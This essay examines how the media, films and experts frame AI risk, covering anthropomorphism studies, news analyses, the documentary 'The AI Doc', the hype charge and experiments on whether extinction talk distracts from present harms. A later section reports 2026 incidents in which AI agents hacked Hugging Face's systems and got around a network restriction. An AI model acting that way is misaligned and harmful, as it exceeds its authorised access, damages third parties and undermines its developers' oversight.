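One scientist suggested replacing "AI" with "software" to check whether a story still makes sense. "Developers may lose control of their software" is still a sensible worry, but "software hates us" would need a lot of explanation. Fiction writers often make AI hate people because a plot needs an opponent.

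The interviewees felt that the media lacked stories about small, everyday improvements, such as help with housework, care for elderly people and wildlife conservation. One interviewee with very poor eyesight was eager for a self-driving car, but their partner hated the idea. Their disagreement doesn't involve salvation or extinction, and a film about it would be hard to sell.

Chubb and colleagues say they studied what experts believed about AI stories, not the stories themselves. Some of those beliefs have become harder to defend. One scientist called the threats to jobs and to humanity "absolute nonsense" because AI systems could do only narrow tasks, and almost all the interviewees thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. But AI agents that can break into another company's computers are not limited to narrow tasks. "That's science fiction" is a poor objection for the same reason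 as "that's religion", since a screenwriter's interest in an idea is not evidence of whether engineers can build it. The interviewees also claimed that talk of superintelligence distracts people from present problems, a claim others have since tested in experiments with headlines about extinction.

### Robots and glowing brains

Better Images of AI's *A Guide for Users and Creators* (2023) lists the stock imagery that accompanies AI stories, including humanoid robots, glowing brains, the Terminator, a great deal of blue, and Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam* with a robot hand. In *The AI Creation Meme* (2020), Singler treats the last of these as an example of how visible religion has become in talk about AI. The picture presents a piece of engineering as the creation of a new kind of being.

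An Oxford researcher interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?* argues that pictures of a lone brain or a robot in a thinking pose may make people think AI is cleverer than it is, though she does not measure this effect. She adds that these pictures show the future rather than the AI already on people's phones. A robot also gives AI a face and a single body, but a chatbot has neither and runs on computers in data centres. A viewer could easily conclude that the danger will come from a physical machine.

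*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) used a nationally representative survey experiment to measure how text and pictures affect support for developing, funding or banning AI. Those questions suit a study of policy opinions, but they don't measure whether viewers think a chatbot has a body or a mind, which is what critics of these pictures worry about most.

### Machines that "think" and "decide"

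Writers also make AI seem human by using verbs that normally apply to people. In their September 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues explain that this comes naturally because people readily see minds where there are none. In a classic experiment, viewers who watched triangles and circles move about described a scene of pursuit and escape. People react to chatbots in the same way because, until recently, only humans could hold a varied conversation. The reviewers call this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds, and think it may persist even in people who know they are talking to a computer.

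One paper lists twenty-one concerns about treating AI as human and argues that the way AI systems are described influences how people understand them. It also accepts that an AI system can pursue goals and act with some independence without having human motives. Calling a system an "agent" may therefore be accurate, but writing that it "wants" revenge adds a claim about its mind that needs separate evidence.

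The experiments give the argument about wording little support. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 815 Americans, most of whom read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after, everyone answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

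When the results for both technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the two wordings on twelve of thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. In an earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of invented products. They similarly found that human-like wording did not make people trust the products more overall, though its effect seemed to vary with the type of product.

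One possible explanation is that readers imagine a mind even when the text doesn't describe one. If people can see a chase in a few moving triangles, removing "think" from a page about chatbots may not stop them from imagining that chatbots think. Hou and colleagues suggest that the effect may be too small for their sample to detect, or that it may build up over years of reading. They can't rule out either from a single session.

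They gave 97 other participants a "Doomsday" packet of published excerpts about catastrophic risks. These readers came to see AI's effect on society less positively and lost some confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which show how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they stayed the same. The Bayes factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, both very strong evidence of a change. The evidence was inconclusive for loss of control, which is central to most warnings about AI.

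The result for safety testing is less secure. The researchers asked different questions about it before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order, so the change in questions may account for some of the change in answers. The result for the question about society is more secure because that question was a single item. The researchers judged the effect of the Doomsday packet only from changes within that group, so that result is less well controlled than the comparison of wordings. They also report "strong evidence" that these readers used more human-like language afterwards, but the Bayes factor for that is 2.671, and they call a slightly larger one, 2.893, weak.

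A text's claims about machines may matter more than its verbs. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) showed each of 1,150 people in Germany one of six mock newspaper articles about factory robots that work alongside people. Each article presented the robots as either good or bad for workers' safety, jobs or autonomy, and all six used the same picture. The positive and negative articles led to different ratings of the robots' risks, benefits and value.

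The negative articles also changed how people weighed risks against benefits. Among readers of positive articles, perceived benefits raised the robots' perceived value by about the same amount whatever the perceived risk. Among readers of negative articles, benefits counted for less when people saw high risks. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a one-step rise in perceived benefits raised perceived value by 0.63 steps for someone who saw average risk, but by only 0.31 for someone one step above average (a step is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread). If the same held for warnings of extinction, they might make the benefits of merging count for less. But the experiment tested articles about factory robots, not superintelligence, and none of them offered readers a merger.

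### Defining AI as a pattern finder

An alternative to policing verbs is to tell people what AI is. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), from the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies public communication, describes a pilot survey of 250 people. The pilot apparently predates ChatGPT, since the experimental surveys that followed it began in July 2022. Participants first defined AI in their own words, and some described it as a sentient, autonomous being. They then read one of five one-sentence definitions and answered questions about AI again.

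About 21% said their understanding had changed. Two definitions increased people's understanding that AI finds patterns in data and reduced their focus on it as sentient or conscious. One says that AI has no awareness or consciousness like a human's, so some readers may have repeated what they had just read. The other only calls AI "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", so repetition is less likely to explain why its readers focused less on sentience or consciousness.

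Everyone in the pilot read a definition, so there was no control group. FrameWorks's later and much larger surveys, which focused on bias in AI, did include a group that read nothing. The definition is also dated. It may discourage talk of sentience, but someone who knows only that AI finds patterns would be unprepared for software that carries out a cyberattack.

### Danger words in the news

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, compared news coverage in the six months before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842. Software then labelled the situations described in each sentence. For example, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" counts as a "Warning".

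Warnings rose nearly 23-fold, from 37 to 845. Much of that increase reflects the growth in coverage, since the total number of labels rose more than sevenfold. Warnings roughly tripled as a share of all labels. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%.

Two of the researchers also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period and sorted them separately. The table gives both readers' counts for sentences in which AI was the source of the danger.

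| Type of danger | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 23 and 21 | 33 and 35 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 and 4 | 17 and 16 |
| Loss of jobs | 6 and 5 | 11 and 16 |
| Specific reported cases | 6 and 0 | 11 and 7 |
| All sentences with AI as the danger | 70 and 62 | 128 and 135 |

Both readers identified AI as the source of danger about twice as often after the release. Sentences about extinction became more common, but their share of this group fell from about a third to about a quarter. The biggest increase was in mentions of "AI risks" that didn't specify a risk. Such phrases leave people to imagine the disaster themselves, and they can draw on many examples from fiction.

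Ryazanov and colleagues measured what journalists published, not how it affected readers, and they don't claim to prove that ChatGPT caused the change. They also found that descriptions of AI as human-like became slightly less common relative to other sentences, falling from 3.22% to 2.33%, but a general reader would still have seen more of them because coverage grew so much.

Earlier findings differ on how frightening news coverage of AI was. Most of the older studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review found coverage positive overall. But *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that news outlets often present AI as frightening, opaque and beyond human control.

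A larger analysis suggests that extinction is still a minor theme. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examines English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of 16,312 articles that mentioned some harm from AI, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political deception, while 7.24% covered existential risks. Those 7.24% are about 1,180 articles, less than 3% of the 42,853 articles about AI in the initial sample. Outlets on the political right covered existential risks somewhat more often than those on the left, at 9.1% against 6.8%. An AI model did the sorting and put nearly 15% of 1,060 checked summaries in a plainly wrong category, so small differences between groups may not mean much.

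Counting danger words also can't show what people disagree about. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines an analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews with people who work in AI. It describes three debates: whether AI's abilities come from experts' designs or emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down its development. Musk's demon metaphor combines the last two, because it presents AI as having a mind of its own and treats that as an obvious reason to stop developing it.

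## Who speaks in these accounts, and the charge of hype

Few viewers can check a claim about superintelligence, so they have to decide whom to believe. A speaker has *expert authority* on a subject only when she knows it well enough for her word to be evidence about it. Someone who trains large AI models can say how they behave in tests, but she may know little about how governments would react to a disaster, and nobody has experience of machines more intelligent than people. Film-makers rarely tell viewers when a speaker goes beyond her expertise, and a caption with her name and job title looks the same whether she is describing her own experiment or guessing about 2050.

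Journalists who don't want to take sides aim for *balance*, giving each serious position on a disputed question a fair hearing. This becomes *false balance* when they give similar room to positions with very unequal support. Climate change is the usual example. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff analysed 636 articles published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Slightly more than half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although climate scientists largely agreed on the first.

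False balance can mislead even people who know how many experts take each side of a question. In experiments Derek Koehler published in 2016, all participants saw these counts, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling strong expert agreement from weak.

AI researchers are much more divided about extinction than climate scientists were about warming. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. However the question was worded, more than a third put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or higher, while many others thought it far less likely. Giving time to both alarm and hope therefore does not by itself make a film guilty of false balance.

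### A father-to-be asks the experts

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Roher, who won an Oscar for *Navalny*, is often on screen. His partner is expecting their son, and he wants to know what kind of world the boy will live in. According to ScreenAnarchy's favourable review, *The AI Doc*, he and Tyrell interviewed more than 30 people.

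The blogger thezvi, in *Movie Review*, goes through the film almost scene by scene. He is not neutral, since he fears that AI will kill everyone. The alarmed researchers come first. Jeffrey Ladish explains that AI wouldn't need to hate people to destroy them, just as road builders don't need to hate ants to destroy a nest in their way. Connor Leahy says that creating things smarter and more capable than people is not safe, and that this needs no further justification. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about sharing a planet with much smarter beings who want other things.

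Roher panics, then asks whether he could find a way to be an optimist. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis tells him that technology has done great things for people throughout history. Guillaume Verdon, who argues for faster development online under the name Beff Jezos, promises that it will do more. The mood darkens again with critics of the harms AI does now, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, and with worries about fake videos, inequality, and the electricity and water that data centres use. The film then turns to the race between companies, and Roher interviews the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg took part, though Musk had agreed to.

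Roher asks his guests whether they would have a child today. The question suits television because it is easy to understand and can't be answered in jargon. Yudkowsky says he won't have one as things stand, Amodei advises people to do what they would have done anyway, and the optimists say there has never been a better time. But the answers are a poor guide to how dangerous each speaker thinks AI is. thezvi expects people to die if companies keep building AI, yet agrees with the optimists about having children, on the grounds that a short life is worth having.

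The order of the interviews matters too. The optimists appear just after the most frightening part, when Roher has said he wants comfort, and a viewer who identifies with him probably wants it as well. thezvi calls this part a quest "to stop freaking out, regardless of the underlying truth", and admires Roher for being so open about it.

The balance may be false, because the two groups get a similar hearing but mostly answer different questions. The optimists argue that AI can do good, which the alarmed researchers readily accept. The researchers' concern is whether people can control it, and by thezvi's account the optimists hardly respond, except to observe that people have always feared new technology. That observation has some merit, since many of those fears turned out to be wrong. However, inventions such as cars and antibiotics have no goals of their own, so their safety record is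 weak evidence about the danger Ladish illustrates with road builders.

thezvi concludes that the optimists on screen brought no arguments because there are no good ones for having nothing to worry about. A film can't show that, since its directors choose whom to invite and which minutes to keep. He mentions himself that the economist Robin Hanson thinks better arguments for a low risk exist. Someone could argue, for example, that each improvement in AI gets harder to find, so people will have years to notice mistakes and correct them. A viewer of *The AI Doc* apparently never hears a serious version of this. The BBC's *Horizon* film had the opposite fault, because its pessimist accepted the enthusiasts' whole forecast.

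### A narrow path instead of a merger

*The AI Doc* gives the same warning as earlier singularity films, but Kurzweil is not in it and none of its reviewers describes an invitation to merge with machines, so it isn't a combined message in the sense used here. Where older accounts proposed merging, the campaigner Tristan Harris proposes a narrow path between rushing AI and stopping it. He argues that if everyone builds and releases AI as fast as possible, people will misuse it disastrously. If everyone stops, he says, humanity will lose the benefits, and stopping would work only if every country agreed, including China.

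The film ends by asking viewers to call their representatives in Congress and to support an international treaty. The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris co-founded, runs a campaign around the film, with a discussion guide on its page *The AI Doc*. Asking for a treaty assumes that voters and governments can still change what happens, which Kurzweil and Musk deny when they talk of inevitability.

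The case for the path has gaps. Almost any policy looks moderate if someone describes a more extreme one on each side of it, so being in the middle is no evidence that it is right. The objection to stopping AI also applies to a treaty that slows it down, because both need China's agreement. Harris might plausibly reply that a modest treaty is easier to agree on, but countries would still have to check that their rivals were complying, and secretly exceeding a limit on the pace of development may be easier than secretly breaking a complete ban. thezvi was disappointed that the film didn't say more about how China might be persuaded.

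He also doubts the claim that the company that does the least safety work will win the race. That claim depends on safety work making a product less useful, which he says hasn't been true so far, and on the competitors being about level. If customers prefer a model that does what they ask, a careful company could win.

### Reviews and audience

Critics mostly liked *The AI Doc*. On Rotten Tomatoes, 86% of 57 reviews were positive, though Metacritic's weighted average of ten reviews was 65 out of 100. Book and Film Globe's *‘The A.I. Doc’ Explores the Perils and the Promise of AI* gave it four stars out of five and called it "delightful, if cloying". ScreenAnarchy thought the directors' refusal to pick a side sounded frustrating at first but reflected real uncertainty. The Bulwark's *How to Be Optimistic About the AI Apocalypse* similarly excused the film's swings between terror and hope as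 a reflection of the times.

The less friendly reviewers wanted more substance. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* found more anxiety than technical rigour in the film and instead recommended a book by Karen Hao, one of the interviewees. The Greek site LiFO reports that the *New York Times* found the film often interesting but in the end more confusing than clarifying. In Russia, ITZine's *The AI Doc обещает разобрать ИИ, но путается в страхах и оптимизме* complained that the directors gave people predicting doom too much time, asked the company heads easy questions and rushed past the low-paid workers whose labour AI depends on.

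Some people with opposite views about AI praised the film. Verdon called it fairly balanced, and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, highly recommended it. Such agreement is unusual. In a 1985 experiment, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed the same news reports about a massacre in Beirut to pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students, and each group thought the reports favoured the other. Praise from both camps suggests that Roher and Tyrell let people state their views in a form they recognised. It doesn't show that those views were equally well supported, and the two camps may have liked different halves of the film.

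The film's total audience is hard to estimate. It took about $1.3 million at the box office, which at $12 a ticket would be fewer than 110,000 people. It reached the streaming service Peacock on 15 May and Netflix on 15 September, according to Antena 3's *Un documentar nou pe Netflix arată „care-i faza” cu AI-ul* (2026). Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of people can now see" it conveniently, a figure that covers everyone who could watch, whether or not they did. Beneath the announcement, a reader in Australia complained that she couldn't find the film on Amazon and that the YouTube link didn't work.

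### Two other films from 2026

Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance the day before *The AI Doc*, attacks the ideas behind the industry. Veatch traces AI through the history of technology and focuses on support for eugenics (the belief that society should control who has children in order to improve the human stock) among the founders of Silicon Valley. One of them, William Shockley, shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, started one of the valley's first semiconductor companies and later campaigned for paying people with low IQ scores to be sterilised. A reviewer for TheWrap welcomed the film as a Molotov cocktail thrown at overinflated AI hype.

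This history is a reason to ask what people mean when they rank minds by intelligence, and who they expect to benefit from a more intelligent successor. But it can't show whether an AI system will escape its builders' control. Eugenicists developed several of the statistical methods that scientists still use, including Karl Pearson's correlation coefficient, which remains valid despite its origins.

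Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* opened at the Tribeca festival in June. In her review for TheWrap, Weitzman (2026) describes a line-up of scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who have dramatically changed their minds about AI. The first is Geoffrey Hinton, aged 78, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now says his main mission is to warn people. Weitzman thought the humans who made AI might be scarier than the technology.

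Somebody who turns against his life's work is persuasive because he has something to lose by admitting the mistake. But a director who looks for such people will find them whether they are common or rare. If 50 out of 1,000 pioneers had become alarmed, Holt could fill a film with them and leave out the other 950. Hinton's reasons deserve attention on their merits, but a survey like Grace's is a much better way than a film to learn how many of his colleagues share them.

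### Who gets quoted, and whether it matters

News reporters have relied heavily on the AI industry. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, examined 760 articles about AI published by six British news outlets in the first eight months of that year. Nearly 60% concerned the industry's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and the proportions may well have changed since. Companies would still have an advantage because they launch products, employ press officers and run the laboratories where most of the news happens.

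Roher faced the same difficulty. He needed the heads of the companies because they know things that nobody outside can check. They could also refuse to appear, as Zuckerberg did. thezvi says that Roher kept the interviews friendly, and defends this because Roher lacked the technical knowledge for harder questions and a hostile tone would have made the guests guarded. That defence is reasonable, but viewers still heard the executives' own account of their plans with nobody present who could contradict it.

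Who delivers a message can affect how people respond to it. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss showed this by giving students identical articles attributed to different sources. Some students were told that an article on whether atomic submarines were practical came from Robert Oppenheimer, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the net share of students whose opinion moved towards the article was 23% with a trusted source and under 7% with a distrusted one. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claim but no longer connected it with the source. If the same happens with documentaries, viewers may remember the claim that AI could end humanity long after they have forgotten who made it and what that person stood to gain.

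People also notice when someone speaks against his own interest. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams reported in 1966 that a convicted criminal barely persuaded students when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. An AI executive who warns about AI also seems to be speaking against his own interest, but someone who suspects that the warning is good for business will see it as self-serving.

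To learn which it is, researchers could show readers the same warning about AI and attribute it at random to a company head, a university scientist or a former employee. They would also need to ask how powerful and valuable readers think the company's products are, because the charge of hype depends on those answers.

### The hype argument

ITZine compares the frightening first part of *The AI Doc* to a commercial for AI companies, which it says sell their technology through fear and exaggeration. Critics of the industry have said this for years. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

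1. Talk of extinction makes AI products look extraordinarily powerful.
2. Companies whose products look powerful attract investment.
3. Companies that warn about their own products also win influence over the rules, and can get rules that suit them.
4. The warnings therefore serve the companies.
5. Companies spread the warnings for that reason.
6. The warnings are therefore false, or at least the public can ignore them.

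GPT-2 is a good example of the first premise. OpenAI announced the language model in February 2019 but withheld the full version for fear that people would misuse it. Newspapers described it as an AI too dangerous to release, which gave the model excellent publicity, though its writing was only passable. OpenAI released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

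Still, customers want a product that is both powerful and obedient. An airline wouldn't advertise planes so fast that the pilots might lose control of them. When Hou and colleagues gave readers a packet of catastrophic warnings, the readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society, which is not what an advertiser wants. Companies also have a simpler way to look powerful, which is to boast without frightening anyone. Antena 3 reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, greeted OpenAI's new model in September by saying that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work) had arrived.

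Investors may react differently from customers, since a small chance of owning the most important technology in history could be worth a great deal to them. This makes the second premise plausible. But investors have also put enormous sums into Nvidia and Meta, whose leaders say little about extinction, so companies clearly do not need to give such warnings to raise money. It is hard to tell whether the warnings help, because the companies that warn the most have also built some of the best models.

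The third premise is partly right. In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. A licence costs a rich company little and may keep a small competitor out. But a year later, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. This record better fits a narrower charge, that companies gain goodwill from general warnings about the future while resisting particular rules that would bind them now. It doesn't fit the idea that talk of extinction is a plan to get regulated.

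The fourth premise is sometimes true, but the fifth doesn't follow from it. A forecast of rain can benefit an umbrella shop even if the forecaster has never heard of the shop. Turing and Good gave their warnings before there was an AI industry to promote, and Vinge gave his more than twenty years before OpenAI existed. In February 2015, months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may have been making an early sales pitch, but it is at least as plausible that he meant it.

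Many of the people who give the warnings have no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Yoshua Bengio, who appears in *The AI Doc*, is a university professor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published answers to questions about the film in which, according to thezvi, it flatly denies that any of this is hype. The treaty it wants would end the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic. These people do have other interests. A charity that warns of extinction depends on donors who fear it, and famous warners get invitations and book contracts. Then again, Hao and Bender have published books attacking the industry, and that is no reason to dismiss their evidence.

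Employees are a harder case because many own shares in the companies they criticise. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of Roher's interviewees, resigned from OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks up to human extinction, wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and asked for protection for staff who criticise their employers in public. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, so they can't have wanted fame. Telling the public not to trust a company also seems unlikely to help sell its products.

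### Incidents that companies disclosed

The events of 2026 are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), which introduces an October interview with Roher and Harris, notes that AI-driven hacks have further alarmed people since the film's release. Antena 3 says some of the fears expressed in the film have come true, citing models that got past the limits of their test environments.

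That is true of a modest version of the fears. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did something their developers had not authorised, which is a loss of control in the everyday sense. It was temporary, it killed nobody, and OpenAI could still shut the agents down. The break-in makes Ladish's argument more credible, since the agents pursued a task by means that nobody wanted, but extinction would require far more than this.

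The hype argument depends on how much the companies lost by disclosing such incidents. Hugging Face was likely to investigate an attack on its own systems, so OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its role secret. The disclosure that an agent got around a network restriction in September and queried an outside chatbot is better evidence of candour, because outsiders might never have noticed. OpenAI also paused training and shelved a model it had planned to sell in October, which must have cost it revenue. Antena 3 adds that Altman postponed OpenAI's stock-market listing, though a company can have many reasons for doing that.

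A critic can answer that reports of these incidents are advertisements too, since a model that can hack another company must be impressive. Some investors may think so. But if critics treat silence as concealment and disclosure as marketing, nothing a company does could count against the charge. They should say in advance what evidence would count against it. Reasonable examples would be a company giving up sales for months, or outside investigators confirming the company's account.

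### A motive is not a refutation

The last premise of the hype argument is wrong even if the others are right. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous, and then hears an executive say that it is. If executives would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 20% of the time when it was false, his statement multiplies the odds of danger by four, and her estimate should rise to about 31%. Now suppose she learns that he profits from the warning and would give it 80% of the time whether or not it was true. His statement is then no evidence about the danger, and her estimate should return to 10%.

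She should not lower her estimate to 2%. His motive removes one reason to believe in the danger, but it isn't evidence against the danger, and it doesn't affect what she has learned from others, such as Hugging Face. Critics make this mistake when they conclude that a claim is false because the people making it profit from it.

The same calculation applies to reassurance and to offers. Kurzweil advises a company that makes brain interfaces, so his enthusiasm for merging is weaker evidence than it would be from someone with no commercial interest in it. Altman tells Roher that OpenAI can use its lead over competitors to make AI safe. Anyone who believes him has a reason to let OpenAI keep going as fast as it can, so the claim is more profitable than any warning in the film. thezvi thought Altman came across about as well as he could have, but doubted that OpenAI had a lead over Anthropic even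 at the time of the interview.

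## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

A warning can be sincere and still do harm if it draws attention away from something more urgent. Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and misinformation think that talk of extinction does exactly this. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, a press release about a paper by academic ethicists, blames technology leaders and the reporters who invite their forecasts. Their claim is the *distraction hypothesis*, and the argument for it is short:

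1. People and institutions have limited attention.
2. Talk of extinction takes some of it.
3. Therefore, the harms AI does now get less attention.

Talk of extinction draws attention from present harms only if it takes attention those harms would otherwise have received. If an editor drops a phone review to make room for a warning about superintelligence, coverage of biased software hasn't shrunk. The warning might even draw attention to present harms, because a reader who is alarmed about AI may go on to read about what it is already doing.

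The hypothesis could also be true of some people or institutions and false of others. Talk of extinction might make readers worry less about bias. It might also leave editors with less space for stories about bias, legislatures with less time for it, and foundations with less money. These possibilities need different evidence, because a reader can easily worry about both problems, while money a foundation spends on one can't also go to the other.

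### Nature's editorial and Price's reply

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editors mainly objected that doomsday stories encourage countries to race to build AI and let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about rules. They also repeated the charge that such talk is good for business.

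In a reply titled *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) accused the editors of forgetting a basic rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

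Price thinks the acceptable risk for a danger to the whole species should be no higher than in commercial aviation, where he estimates about one serious accident per 10 million flights. Many of the AI researchers in Grace's survey put the risk from AI at 10% or more, which is at least a million times his limit. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set the danger aside. He considers the objection that this rule would let people demand attention for any fantasy, however unlikely, if the imagined disaster was big enough, and replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny.

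Price is right that a disaster doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention, but this answers only part of the editorial. Someone could accept his rule and still think that, in practice, talk of extinction leaves less time for problems like biased hiring software. The rule also doesn't determine how to divide the time, since present harms are already happening and so meet any threshold of likelihood. Price admits that time and money are finite and sensibly recommends that one community work on both kinds of risk, but this doesn't show how talk of extinction has affected attention to present harms.

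### Three experiments with headlines

The best evidence about individuals comes from three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported them in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they couldn't invent one afterwards to fit the results.

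Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't distort the results.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's *capability*, but the question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" something, which mixes what AI will do with what it could do. In Study 2 they therefore gave separate ratings for the *likelihood* of each outcome within ten years and its *impact* if it happened. In Study 3 they rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table gives the effects of reading the existential headlines. A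 p-value reported as 0.00 rounds to zero.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
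| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should have fallen. Six of the seven effects on those ratings were positive, though most were too weak to distinguish from chance. The exception was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower.

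The credibility of that drop depends partly on how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and they preregistered 69. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one test in twenty will pass when there is no effect. If all 69 effects were zero, three or four would be expected to pass anyway, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 97%. Adjusting the p-values for the number of tests raises them. In Study 2, for example, the apparent rise in the likelihood of immediate risks has a p-value of 0.03 before adjustment and 0.37 after.

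The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 has an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual limit, but 0.049 would have been hardly any stronger as evidence. A critic could also object to adjusting for the other 68 tests, since distraction was the main question. Repeating the test is a better way to settle this than arguing about the threshold, and Study 3 repeated it and found an effect of +0.11. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is compatible with a small distraction effect but not with one as large as in Study 2. However, Study 3 had no participants in the UK, so it can't rule out that the drop was real there.

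Participants also considered immediate risks more likely than existential ones throughout. Yet they rated the potential impact of both about equally, which is odd because existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps they didn't take the catastrophe literally, or perhaps "significant" was too vague for them to distinguish job losses from extinction.

### What the ratings leave out

Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, and concern isn't scarce in the way attention is. A participant can give bias and extinction nine out of ten each, and it costs her nothing. The earlier studies also included rankings, which do force a choice, but the published verdict on distraction depends on the ratings. (Message tests that rank themes by their power to mobilise people force a choice too, though for a different purpose.)

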